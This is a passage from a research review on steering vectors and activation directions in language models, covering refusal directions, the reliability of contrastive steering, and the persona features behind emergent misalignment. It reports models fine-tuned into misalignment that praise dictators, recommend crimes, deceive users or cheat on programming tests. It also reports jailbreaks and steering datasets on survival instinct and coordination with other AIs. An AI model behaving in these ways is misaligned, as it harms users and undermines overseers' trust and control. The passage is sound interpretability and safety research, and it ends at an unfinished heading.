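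Refusal rates close to 100%, however, leave little room for differences between directions to show. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in the other models. It raised the two rates only to 65% and 70% in Llama-3 8B, and it had practically no effect in Qwen 7B, where they were 50% and 47%.

The directions differed more clearly in the style of refusal they produced. In Gemma, adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person led to replies about being an AI without feelings or a body, and a judge model found that all 25 replies cited Gemma's limitations. Adding the direction for incomplete requests led to replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean". But the match between direction and style varies between models. In Llama and Qwen, adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced appeals to safety (48% of replies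 in Llama and 64% in Qwen).

Removing directions gave different results from adding them. Removing the direction for one category usually failed to stop most refusals in a mixed set of prompts, although a few directions stopped more in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped most refusals in the set. Joad and colleagues also report that removing their main safety direction largely stopped safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with its small effect on the mixed set.

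They explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features, each with its own direction. Some features associated with refusal were active in all 11 categories, forming a shared core, while others were specific to one or a few. Adding an average of ten refusal features also made the models refuse, while random features had much weaker effects. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of features that all include the core.

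With such a core, addition and removal tests could lead to different conclusions, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the direction for category i is dᵢ = c + tᵢ, where c is the core, tᵢ is specific to the category, and all of these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two of the directions is then 1/2, which is within the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding any of the directions pushes the activation along c, so all of them can cause refusals.

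Now take a request from another category, with the activation a = c + tⱼ relative to the average harmless request. Removing dᵢ subtracts

((a · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ = ½(c + tᵢ)

and leaves half of the core, which may be enough for the model to refuse. The average of all 11 directions is m = c + (t₁ + … + t₁₁)/11. Both a · m and ‖m‖² equal 1 + 1/11, so removal subtracts exactly m, and the core disappears completely. A direction fitted to one kind of refusal can therefore cause refusals in general, while removing it leaves most refusals of other kinds in place.

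## How often one direction is not enough

Researchers chose to study sentiment, truth, honesty and refusal, and these may be unusually easy cases. To predict whether other properties have a direction that works, we would like to know how often researchers have found one when they looked. That rate depends on what counts as working, because finding some direction takes almost no effort.

### Why finding a direction is cheap

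A difference in means exists for any two sets of texts, even if the experimenter shuffled the texts and split the pile at random. A probe that separates the two sets perfectly is often just as easy to get. A linear probe for activations of d numbers has d + 1 adjustable quantities, the d weights in w and the constant c. Requiring it to output 1 for one set and −1 for the other gives one equation per text:

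w · aᵢ + c = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

If n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position (roughly, no coincidences such as three points on one line), these equations have a solution for any labels yᵢ. In two dimensions, a straight line can split the corners of a triangle in every way, but it can't separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the limit is 4,097 texts. An experimenter who labelled 256 prompts by tossing a coin could therefore still find a probe that matched every label.

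The difference in means can mislead in the same way. Suppose the 4,096 numbers are independent noise and the experimenter splits 256 texts at random into two equal sets. Each text contributes to its own set's average, which moves its score about √(4,096/256) = 4 standard deviations towards the correct side of the midpoint. Almost all 256 texts would land on the correct side, while new texts would land on either side at random. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

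Testing a direction on held-out texts shows whether it fit the original texts only by luck, and the main studies of sentiment, truth, honesty and refusal all included this test. But the test doesn't rule out a confound that the old and new texts share, such as the obedience that accompanied honesty in Zou and colleagues' prompts.

Random directions provide a second baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2 is therefore about six times the typical size for random directions, though the two share only 1% of their squared length.

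Adding a random vector as a control tests whether any push of that size would change the behaviour. This is a reasonable test, because a random vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along the direction of interest. A random direction is a much weaker control for removal. Removing one takes away on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so we would expect it to do almost nothing. Removing a fitted direction usually takes away far more, and might do damage for that reason alone. A stricter control is a direction fitted to a different contrast. For example, Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely and unlikely text worked almost as well in one test as the direction for truth.

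### One method, many behaviours

The best evidence about how often one direction is not enough comes from studies that apply one method to many behaviours. Most of them use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced. CAA takes a multiple-choice question in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other its opposite, appends each answer letter in turn, and records the model's activation at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations over many questions, and CAA adds a multiple of it at every token after the prompt.

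*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tests seven behaviours on Llama 2 chat models, with 50 held-out questions for each, and reports that CAA consistently steers all of them. The table gives the average probability that the 13B model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
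| Accepting changes to its goals | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Sycophancy is an exception, since adding its vector made the model slightly less sycophantic. Its score also fell when a system prompt encouraged sycophancy (from 0.67 to 0.63) and when one discouraged it (from 0.60 to 0.57). These drops are small for 50 questions, and GPT-4's ratings of the model's free-text answers moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours. Still, an exception among seven behaviours is a first hint that the method doesn't always work.

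Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets. They kept the AI-risk datasets from the original study and picked most of the others at random from a large collection of machine-written questions about personality, politics, ethics and goals, so their list is closer to a fair sample than a hand-picked list would be. For each question, they varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They call the slope of this difference against the multiplier steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

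Many behaviours were unsteerable by median slope, and on several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs. On the datasets that were hard to steer, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. Noise alone would also make about half of the slopes negative, but the two clusters suggest that the vector had a real effect on something other than the behaviour it was named after.

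The answer format affected how well steering worked. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the vector shouldn't have favoured either. Yet the models were easier to steer towards "B" on some datasets and towards "A" on others, and generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These biases explained a large part of the variation in steering between inputs on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

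The failures don't seem to come from steering at the wrong layer, because repeating the search on the worst datasets led to the same layer. They also aren't limited to one model. The rank correlation between steerability in Llama-2-7B and in Qwen-1.5-14B was 0.77, so success depends mostly on the dataset. Vectors that worked well usually still worked when Tan and colleagues changed the prompt, but they transferred less well to prompts that already changed the unsteered model's behavior. This is a problem because steering is often meant to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

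In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect. On 36 datasets from the same collection, about one third of inputs to Llama-2-7B moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. This counts any drop in the logit difference, including drops too small to change the model's answer. The average effect was still positive for all seven ways they tried of writing the training prompts. If a vector raises the score by 1 on two thirds of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +1/3, and a study that reports only averages will record a success.

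Vectors trained on the same questions with different prompts had cosines with each other as low as 0.07 but performed similarly. As with the refusal cones, quite different directions can have similar effects.

Braun and colleagues also found that, in the datasets on which steering works, the differences for individual questions point in similar directions and the two sets of activations overlap little along the vector. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a model represents non-linearly, so that no fixed vector could approximate them well. The correlations don't establish this, because the differences would also point in different directions if a dataset mixed several behaviours, each with its own direction. Tan and colleagues mention this possibility.

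All of these failure rates come from multiple-choice questions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had Llama 3.1 8B write free text for 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. For comparison, they also told the model to show each behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
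| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but is less able to supply knowledge. This is plausible, since a fixed vector can hold little of Marie Curie's biography. It is also encouraging for character directions, because malice is more like a personality trait than a biography. But the steered replies were much less relevant to the question than prompted ones (an average score of 44.0, compared with about 80) and much less coherent (49.3, compared with about 88). The ranking of the categories is also uncertain, because archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength.

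Bas and Novak found no relationship between the trait score and the distance between the two sets of activations (the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045). They measured different things from Braun and colleagues, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Bas and Novak used the distance alone and the final score. Braun and colleagues compared the distance with the spread within each set, and measured how much steering changed the model. A large distance is little help if the activations within each set are even more spread out.

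We can't derive a single percentage from these studies. A steering vector made in the standard way usually pushes a model in the intended direction on average, but in the best-measured model it pushes the wrong way on about a third of inputs, and some behaviours hardly respond. The studies include no comparable base rate for removing a direction, so we can't say how many behaviours would pass the two-way test that refusal passed.

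### When a better search finds a direction

If CAA fails on a behaviour, there may still be a direction for it that CAA doesn't find. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, report steering models towards a wide range of concepts, including human languages, programming languages, science subjects and Shakespearean English. They say earlier contrastive methods couldn't steer models towards some of these. The study later appeared in *Science*, according to MIT News.

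For each layer, they train a non-linear function f to predict the concept from activations. They then work out how f responds to small changes in each activation x, and average over the n training texts:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest at xᵢ. The prediction is most sensitive overall to the direction that M stretches most, which becomes the layer's concept vector. The procedure then retrains f with more weight on the directions that affected the prediction more, and repeats. It can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts.

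This is good evidence that many concepts can be steered with vectors, but it supports a weaker claim than "one direction per concept". Beaglehole and colleagues add a different vector at every layer and choose the strength separately for each concept and model. A search like this will succeed more often than a single vector at one layer with a fixed multiplier, which Braun and colleagues mostly used. To compare the two success rates, we would need to know the share of inputs on which each concept's vectors work at one fixed strength. One planned next step is to adapt the steering to specific inputs, according to UC San Diego Today's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. That would move further from a fixed direction, as Zou and colleagues did with their contrast vectors.

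Their detection results show how much can depend on the fitting method. The table gives the accuracy of three methods at detecting hallucinations from a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For the second column, they transferred the directions they had learned from question answering.

| Method | Question answering | General hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear predictor | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% |
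| Zou and colleagues' method | 77.3% | 80.1% |

On question answering, the non-linear predictor had no advantage over logistic regression, but Zou and colleagues' method did much worse. Someone who tried only that method might have concluded that the model represents hallucination poorly. On general hallucinations, the same method came close to the non-linear predictor, and logistic regression did worse. The number of properties that seem to lack a good direction therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people have searched for one.

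### Properties that need more than one dimension

No single direction can fully capture some properties. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature has several dimensions. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent groups is a place's latitude and longitude. A feature that cannot be split this way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

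Engels and colleagues grouped similar sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found that both models represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. Their interventions suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months.

If the days of the week lie on a circle, adding one fixed vector can't move every day forward by one. Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43). An experimenter who tested this vector on every day would therefore see it move some days backwards.

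The paper's title started a discussion about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues have since clarified that the circle can be called linear, because it lies in a two-dimensional subspace. They deny only that it is one-dimensional.

In a later reply, *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring, not points on a continuous circle. When they moved an activation around the ring at constant speed in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. We would expect a continuous representation to produce a more even change.

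They also tested whether the positions between days represent the time of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Mentioning an early or late hour shifted the activation towards the previous or next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates late from early hours, with the part along the ring removed, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

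This reply weakens the case for a continuous ring, but seven states around a circle still need a plane rather than a single direction. The averages of seven sets of texts can span up to six dimensions, so two is fewer than one might expect. Almost all the earlier studies compared just two sets, which suits properties with two poles, such as positive and negative or refusing and complying. A property with many values, such as which public figure a model is imitating, could need many dimensions, and a comparison of two sets would not reveal them.

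### Whether failures go unpublished

Researchers who look for a direction and find nothing useful may not publish the result, so published work may overstate how often directions exist. None of these studies looked for unpublished failures. Direct evidence would require something like a list of properties that researchers committed to before running any experiments.

There is some indirect evidence that failures go unreported. Panickssery and colleagues reported success on all seven of their behaviours, while Tan and colleagues found many failures with the same method, CAA, in a broader and mostly random selection. But part of this contrast arises because Tan and colleagues measured each input separately. They point out that earlier work, including Zou and colleagues', hadn't studied variation between inputs, and say that the lack of error bars may have led to over-optimistic claims. Bas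 and Novak also cite a 2024 evaluation by Pres and colleagues, who tested CAA more rigorously and found it less effective than previously reported. Both criticisms concern what researchers measured and don't imply that anyone left out an experiment.

Selection can also happen within a study. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by its effect on the held-out questions themselves. Even if the effects were pure noise, the best of 30 or 40 layers would be about two standard deviations above average. Noise can't explain their whole result, because the same few layers did best for every behaviour. But the reported effects are probably somewhat too large. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their refusal vector on new instructions. Panickssery and colleagues also recommend plotting the activations first, to judge whether a dataset will produce an effective vector. This is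 sensible, but researchers who do it may discard unpromising datasets that would otherwise have counted as failures.

However, negative results do get published, including those of Tan and colleagues, Braun and colleagues, and Levinstein and Herrmann. But all of them tested already well-known methods, and a failure is more interesting when it contradicts a prominent claim. Publication bias is therefore probably less of a worry for sentiment, truth, honesty and refusal, which many groups have re-examined, than for estimates of how many other properties have a direction. For example, a failed search for a patience direction would not contradict any existing claim.

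## Character directions in prompted and fine-tuned models

Researchers began looking for a malice direction because of an unexpected fine-tuning result. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes Betley and colleagues' most important control, which presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. Since the code was nearly identical, the difference presumably lies in what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote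 it.

Nadaf sets out two explanations for why such narrow training affects behaviour on other topics. The first is that the model infers from the bad examples that it is imitating an author who behaves badly on every topic. The second is that some of the weight changes that help with insecure code also happen to affect other behaviour. A character direction fits the first explanation better. The direction would have to exist before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on different bad examples should move the model along it.

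Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects also caused emergent misalignment, while good advice on those subjects didn't. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This counts against Zhao and colleagues' conjecture that emergent misalignment works through a shared refusal representation, since this version had little refusal behaviour to lose.

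### Features that fine-tuning strengthens

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues compared its activations before and after fine-tuning. They expected a few directions to account for much of the change, and cited the refusal result as one reason. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for part of its pre-training text. This gave 2.1 million features.
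2. Run the model on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning, and pick out the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
3. Add each of these directions to the original GPT-4o, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Subtract the same ten directions from misaligned models, and interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

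The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Chance wouldn't explain why the same features that cause misalignment in one model also reduce it in others, though a search through 1,000 features could find some that cause it by chance.

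The toxic persona feature provides much more direct evidence than the earlier studies did that training moves a model along a direction. The rise in the feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison. The feature also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tests and also scored zero for misalignment, but the feature had become more active and the model deceived users more often.

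The other nine features complicate the idea of a single malice direction. Several concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or scathing reviews. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. For example, the insecure-code model was more likely to mention a desire for control, and the bad-advice models were more likely to give harmful advice. None of these mixtures matched the effect of any one feature.

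### Directions shared between misaligned models

If several kinds of fine-tuning bring out the same character, a direction found in one misaligned model should work in others. Soligo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, tested this using the difference in mean activations between a misaligned model's aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. This is close to the two-way test for refusal, but here the direction also transferred between separately trained models. Soligo and colleagues also found vectors for specific kinds of misalignment, so a general direction can exist alongside narrower ones.

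Nadaf directly compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each model, Nadaf took the average change in activations and removed the part common to all fine-tuning. The remaining changes had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matched size and form. Training on risky financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and training on bad medical advice had a smaller effect on answers to financial questions.

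A replication in smaller models produced less clear-cut results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This is better than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because changes that come only from training on medicine, for example, cancel out. From the features that rose most, they selected about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, deception, sarcasm or similar themes, and added each to a model trained on good advice.

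| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from one feature | Misalignment rates from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The best Gemma 3 feature, much like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, responds to attempts to jailbreak the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. It caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning did, but no single feature in Qwen caused as much misalignment as even the least misaligned of the three fine-tuned models showed. Four fifths of the selected features caused no coherent misalignment, although the selection was better than chance. The selected features averaged 2.2–4.6% in the three models Vetter and colleagues report, compared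 with at most 0.2% for features chosen at random from the same lists.

They also found that the size of a feature's rise during fine-tuning didn't predict how much misalignment it caused when added, so a model can move far along a direction that has little to do with its new behaviour. How much misalignment a feature caused also didn't predict how well subtracting it would suppress misalignment. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature cut misalignment to about 1%, but subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment in that model didn't restore alignment across the three fields.

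Adding features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. For example, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role lowered the misalignment rate of Llama's medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%. Misalignment responds both to directions for bad characters and to directions for the ordinary assistant, and it isn't clear that these are opposite ends of a single direction.

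### Distance from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) treated the assistant as a character and compared it with hundreds of others, rather than with a single opposite, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and asked each model the same 240 questions under every prompt. After a judge model discarded answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

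In a principal component analysis of these vectors, 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The first dimension was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards one end, and ghosts, bards and other fantastical or theatrical characters were towards the other. The ordinary assistant was almost at the edge of the range on this dimension, but near the middle on the others. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for all roles the model fully adopted. The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first dimension in the middle layer of each model.

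Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, its answer normally named the company that had developed it. With moderate steering, its answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful role, which was 65% to 89% without steering.

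A model can move along the axis without anyone intervening on its activations. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous turn. Drift may therefore be mostly a response to what the user has just written, rather than something that builds up inside the model.

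The axis measures distance from the assistant, not malice. Lu and colleagues prompted the models to adopt a role and then made a harmful request. Models further from the assistant complied more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon complied more. Since position on the axis doesn't distinguish these two roles, a direction for malice has to be a different one.

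The same study also used the axis to limit drift. If v is the axis scaled to unit length, h is the activation and τ is a chosen minimum, the intervention replaces h with

h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

With a minimum of 5, the intervention moves an activation at position 2 up to 5 and leaves one at position 6 unchanged. Applying it at 8 layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by almost 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Because it leaves most assistant-like activations unchanged, it is less likely to disturb ordinary answers than adding a fixed vector everywhere. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum based on how well they worked, and they doubt that a single linear direction captures everything about the assistant's character.

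### A subspace taken before fine-tuning

The features that rise after fine-tuning could be consequences of misalignment rather than causes. Nadaf tried to rule this out by fixing the directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The method resembles the one for the honesty direction. The model writes an answer under a neutral prompt, then reads it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. The answer is identical both times, so the difference in activations must come from the description.

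As with the honesty direction, the difference could partly reflect whether the answer obeys the prompt. Using an answer written under a neutral prompt reduces this problem, since it isn't written to follow either instruction. It may not remove the problem, because such an answer probably fits the cautious speaker better than the reckless one.

Nadaf kept four dimensions for each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code) and compared the resulting subspaces. Overlap is 1 if two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The average overlap was 0.513, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. For random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional activation space, the average would be 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

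The overlap is 657 times the chance value, but this ratio is weak evidence about character, because almost any contrast that means the same thing in every field would produce more overlap than chance. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. A better test is whether the shared persona subspace is just part of the shared style subspace. The overlap between those two was 0.182, so most of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, though the two are clearly related.

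The main experiments removed this subspace or added it, at different stages:

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% of answers misaligned | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Removed from an already misaligned model as it writes | Misalignment falls by 36.0% | Rises by 1.6% with a random subspace removed |
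| Added to the model that was never fine-tuned | Up to 45.4% of answers misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Weight updates along the subspace blocked during fine-tuning | 26.6% of answers misaligned | 26.7% without blocking |

Adding the subspace at increasing strengths gave misaligned answers at rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Removing it during fine-tuning left no misaligned answers in any of 83 groups of questions. The subspace partly overlaps with the Assistant Axis (an average cosine of 0.565), but removing only the part at right angles to that axis also kept the rate at 0.0%. So the result doesn't depend on pushing the model away from, or towards, its usual assistant role.

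As with single directions, a random subspace is a weak control for removal. Nadaf matched the number of dimensions but not the share of the activation they carry, and acknowledges this. Coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100 during the experiment, so the removal didn't simply break the model.

The test in the second row of the table is the most similar to the refusal test, which also removed a direction from a finished model. About two thirds of the misalignment remained after the removal. The subspace seems necessary for the misalignment to form in this model, but once it has formed, other parts of the activation can carry much of it. Nadaf acknowledges that removal may also be a weaker intervention when a model is already fine-tuned.

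Fine-tuning depends on the subspace, yet it works normally when weight updates can't write along it. One possible explanation is that existing weights already write into the subspace. If fine-tuning changes the input to those weights, the activations can move along the subspace even though the updates themselves don't write along it. The blocking and removal experiments also used different fine-tuning set-ups, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

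### What the subspace study leaves open

Removing the subspace prevented misalignment, but it also prevented the model from learning the bad behaviour it was being trained on, and the score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. We therefore can't tell whether the subspace carries a general tendency towards malice or the ability to play any bad character, including a reckless adviser on one subject. A harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same removal, but both scores come from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so Nadaf doesn't treat either as independent evidence.

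Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights afterwards each failed in a different way. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from a fine-tuned model's weight changes, but it made up only 0.3% of those changes and misalignment didn't fall. Another edit stopped certain weights from writing into the subspace, but adding the subspace back caused misalignment at the same strength as before, and about 97% of a newly extracted subspace lay inside the one the edit was supposed to have cleared. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes, so a different method might still work.

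The study's evidence about intent is much weaker than its evidence from removal and addition. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code given an educational purpose. The insecure version raised the relative probability of misaligned answers more in 69% of question groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. A step on harmless chat data pointed slightly more toward misalignment than the step on insecure code did. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational models 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Training this model therefore didn't reproduce the control result that had made emergent misalignment look like a change of character.

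These results all come from one model at one size, fine-tuned with one method. Nadaf cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in open-weight models, but Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four open-weight models they tested. Results on intervention also vary. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment at two other model sizes by removing a persona direction during fine-tuning. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the model compensates for the constant push.

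### Whether the structure precedes fine-tuning

Nadaf shows that the subspace exists before harmful fine-tuning, but the model had already been trained as an assistant, which could have created or sharpened the subspace. The other feature studies also leave open whether training creates such features. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder before looking at the fine-tuned models and then kept it fixed, and Vetter and colleagues did much the same. A fixed list of features can show that existing ones become more active, but it can't show that fine-tuning creates new ones, so any feature found this way was already there.

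Lu and colleagues found that the main dimensions of variation between roles were nearly identical in Gemma's base and chat models. But they ran the base model on answers that the chat model had written in character, so part of the similarity could come from the texts. In a more informative experiment, they added the chat model's Assistant Axis to a base model and had it continue phrases such as "My job is to". The base model then described helpful human professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and mentioned religious purposes less often. The axis apparently begins as something like a direction for helpful people, and later training associates it with being an AI.

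The most direct evidence comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 published checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the prompts described a character called Alex who did or didn't have the trait, and asked what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. The researchers used a judge model to select coherent answers that fitted the description, then calculated the vector as the difference in means between the two sets.

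Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. Before that, the model couldn't write well enough for the method to work, so the representations may have formed earlier. The evil vector's effect levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Vectors from early versions of the model could still steer the finished chat model. Results were qualitatively similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

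Adding the evil vector also changed how the chat model answered questions as itself, so the representation of a bad character in a story evidently overlaps with whatever makes the model behave badly. Without this result, a direction found from stories about Alex might be thought to represent a property of the text and not of the model, as the sentiment direction does.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists throughout training, which goes somewhat further than their measurements support. The earliest vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so they share about 9% of their squared length. That is far more than two random directions would share, but the refusal studies found that quite different directions can have similar effects. A safer conclusion is that a usable direction for evil exists from early on and changes considerably during training.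 They also didn't fine-tune on narrow bad examples, so their results don't show that emergent misalignment uses this direction.

Vetter and colleagues tried to identify the kinds of text that might have produced such features. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that had caused misalignment. Many described villains, domination or manipulation, while the sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on many topics. They then turned the documents into question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned models on them. When the training answers kept the human-written content and tone, the misalignment rate was at most 4.6%, and the model with that rate also gave many incoherent answers. When GPT-4o-mini used the documents only as a starting point for new pairs, the rate reached 10.4%, and fewer than 10% of the fine-tuned model's answers were incoherent.

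The content of the documents mattered, since pairs based on random documents caused less misalignment at similar levels of coherence. But villainous content wasn't enough without the right kind of answer. One interpretation Vetter and colleagues offer is that the character already exists after pre-training and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role. Text about a villain would then have little effect, because the connection forms when the assistant answers like one. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from an effect of some other property of machine-written text, because no one has yet tried human-written answers in the proper format.

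### A loss of characters

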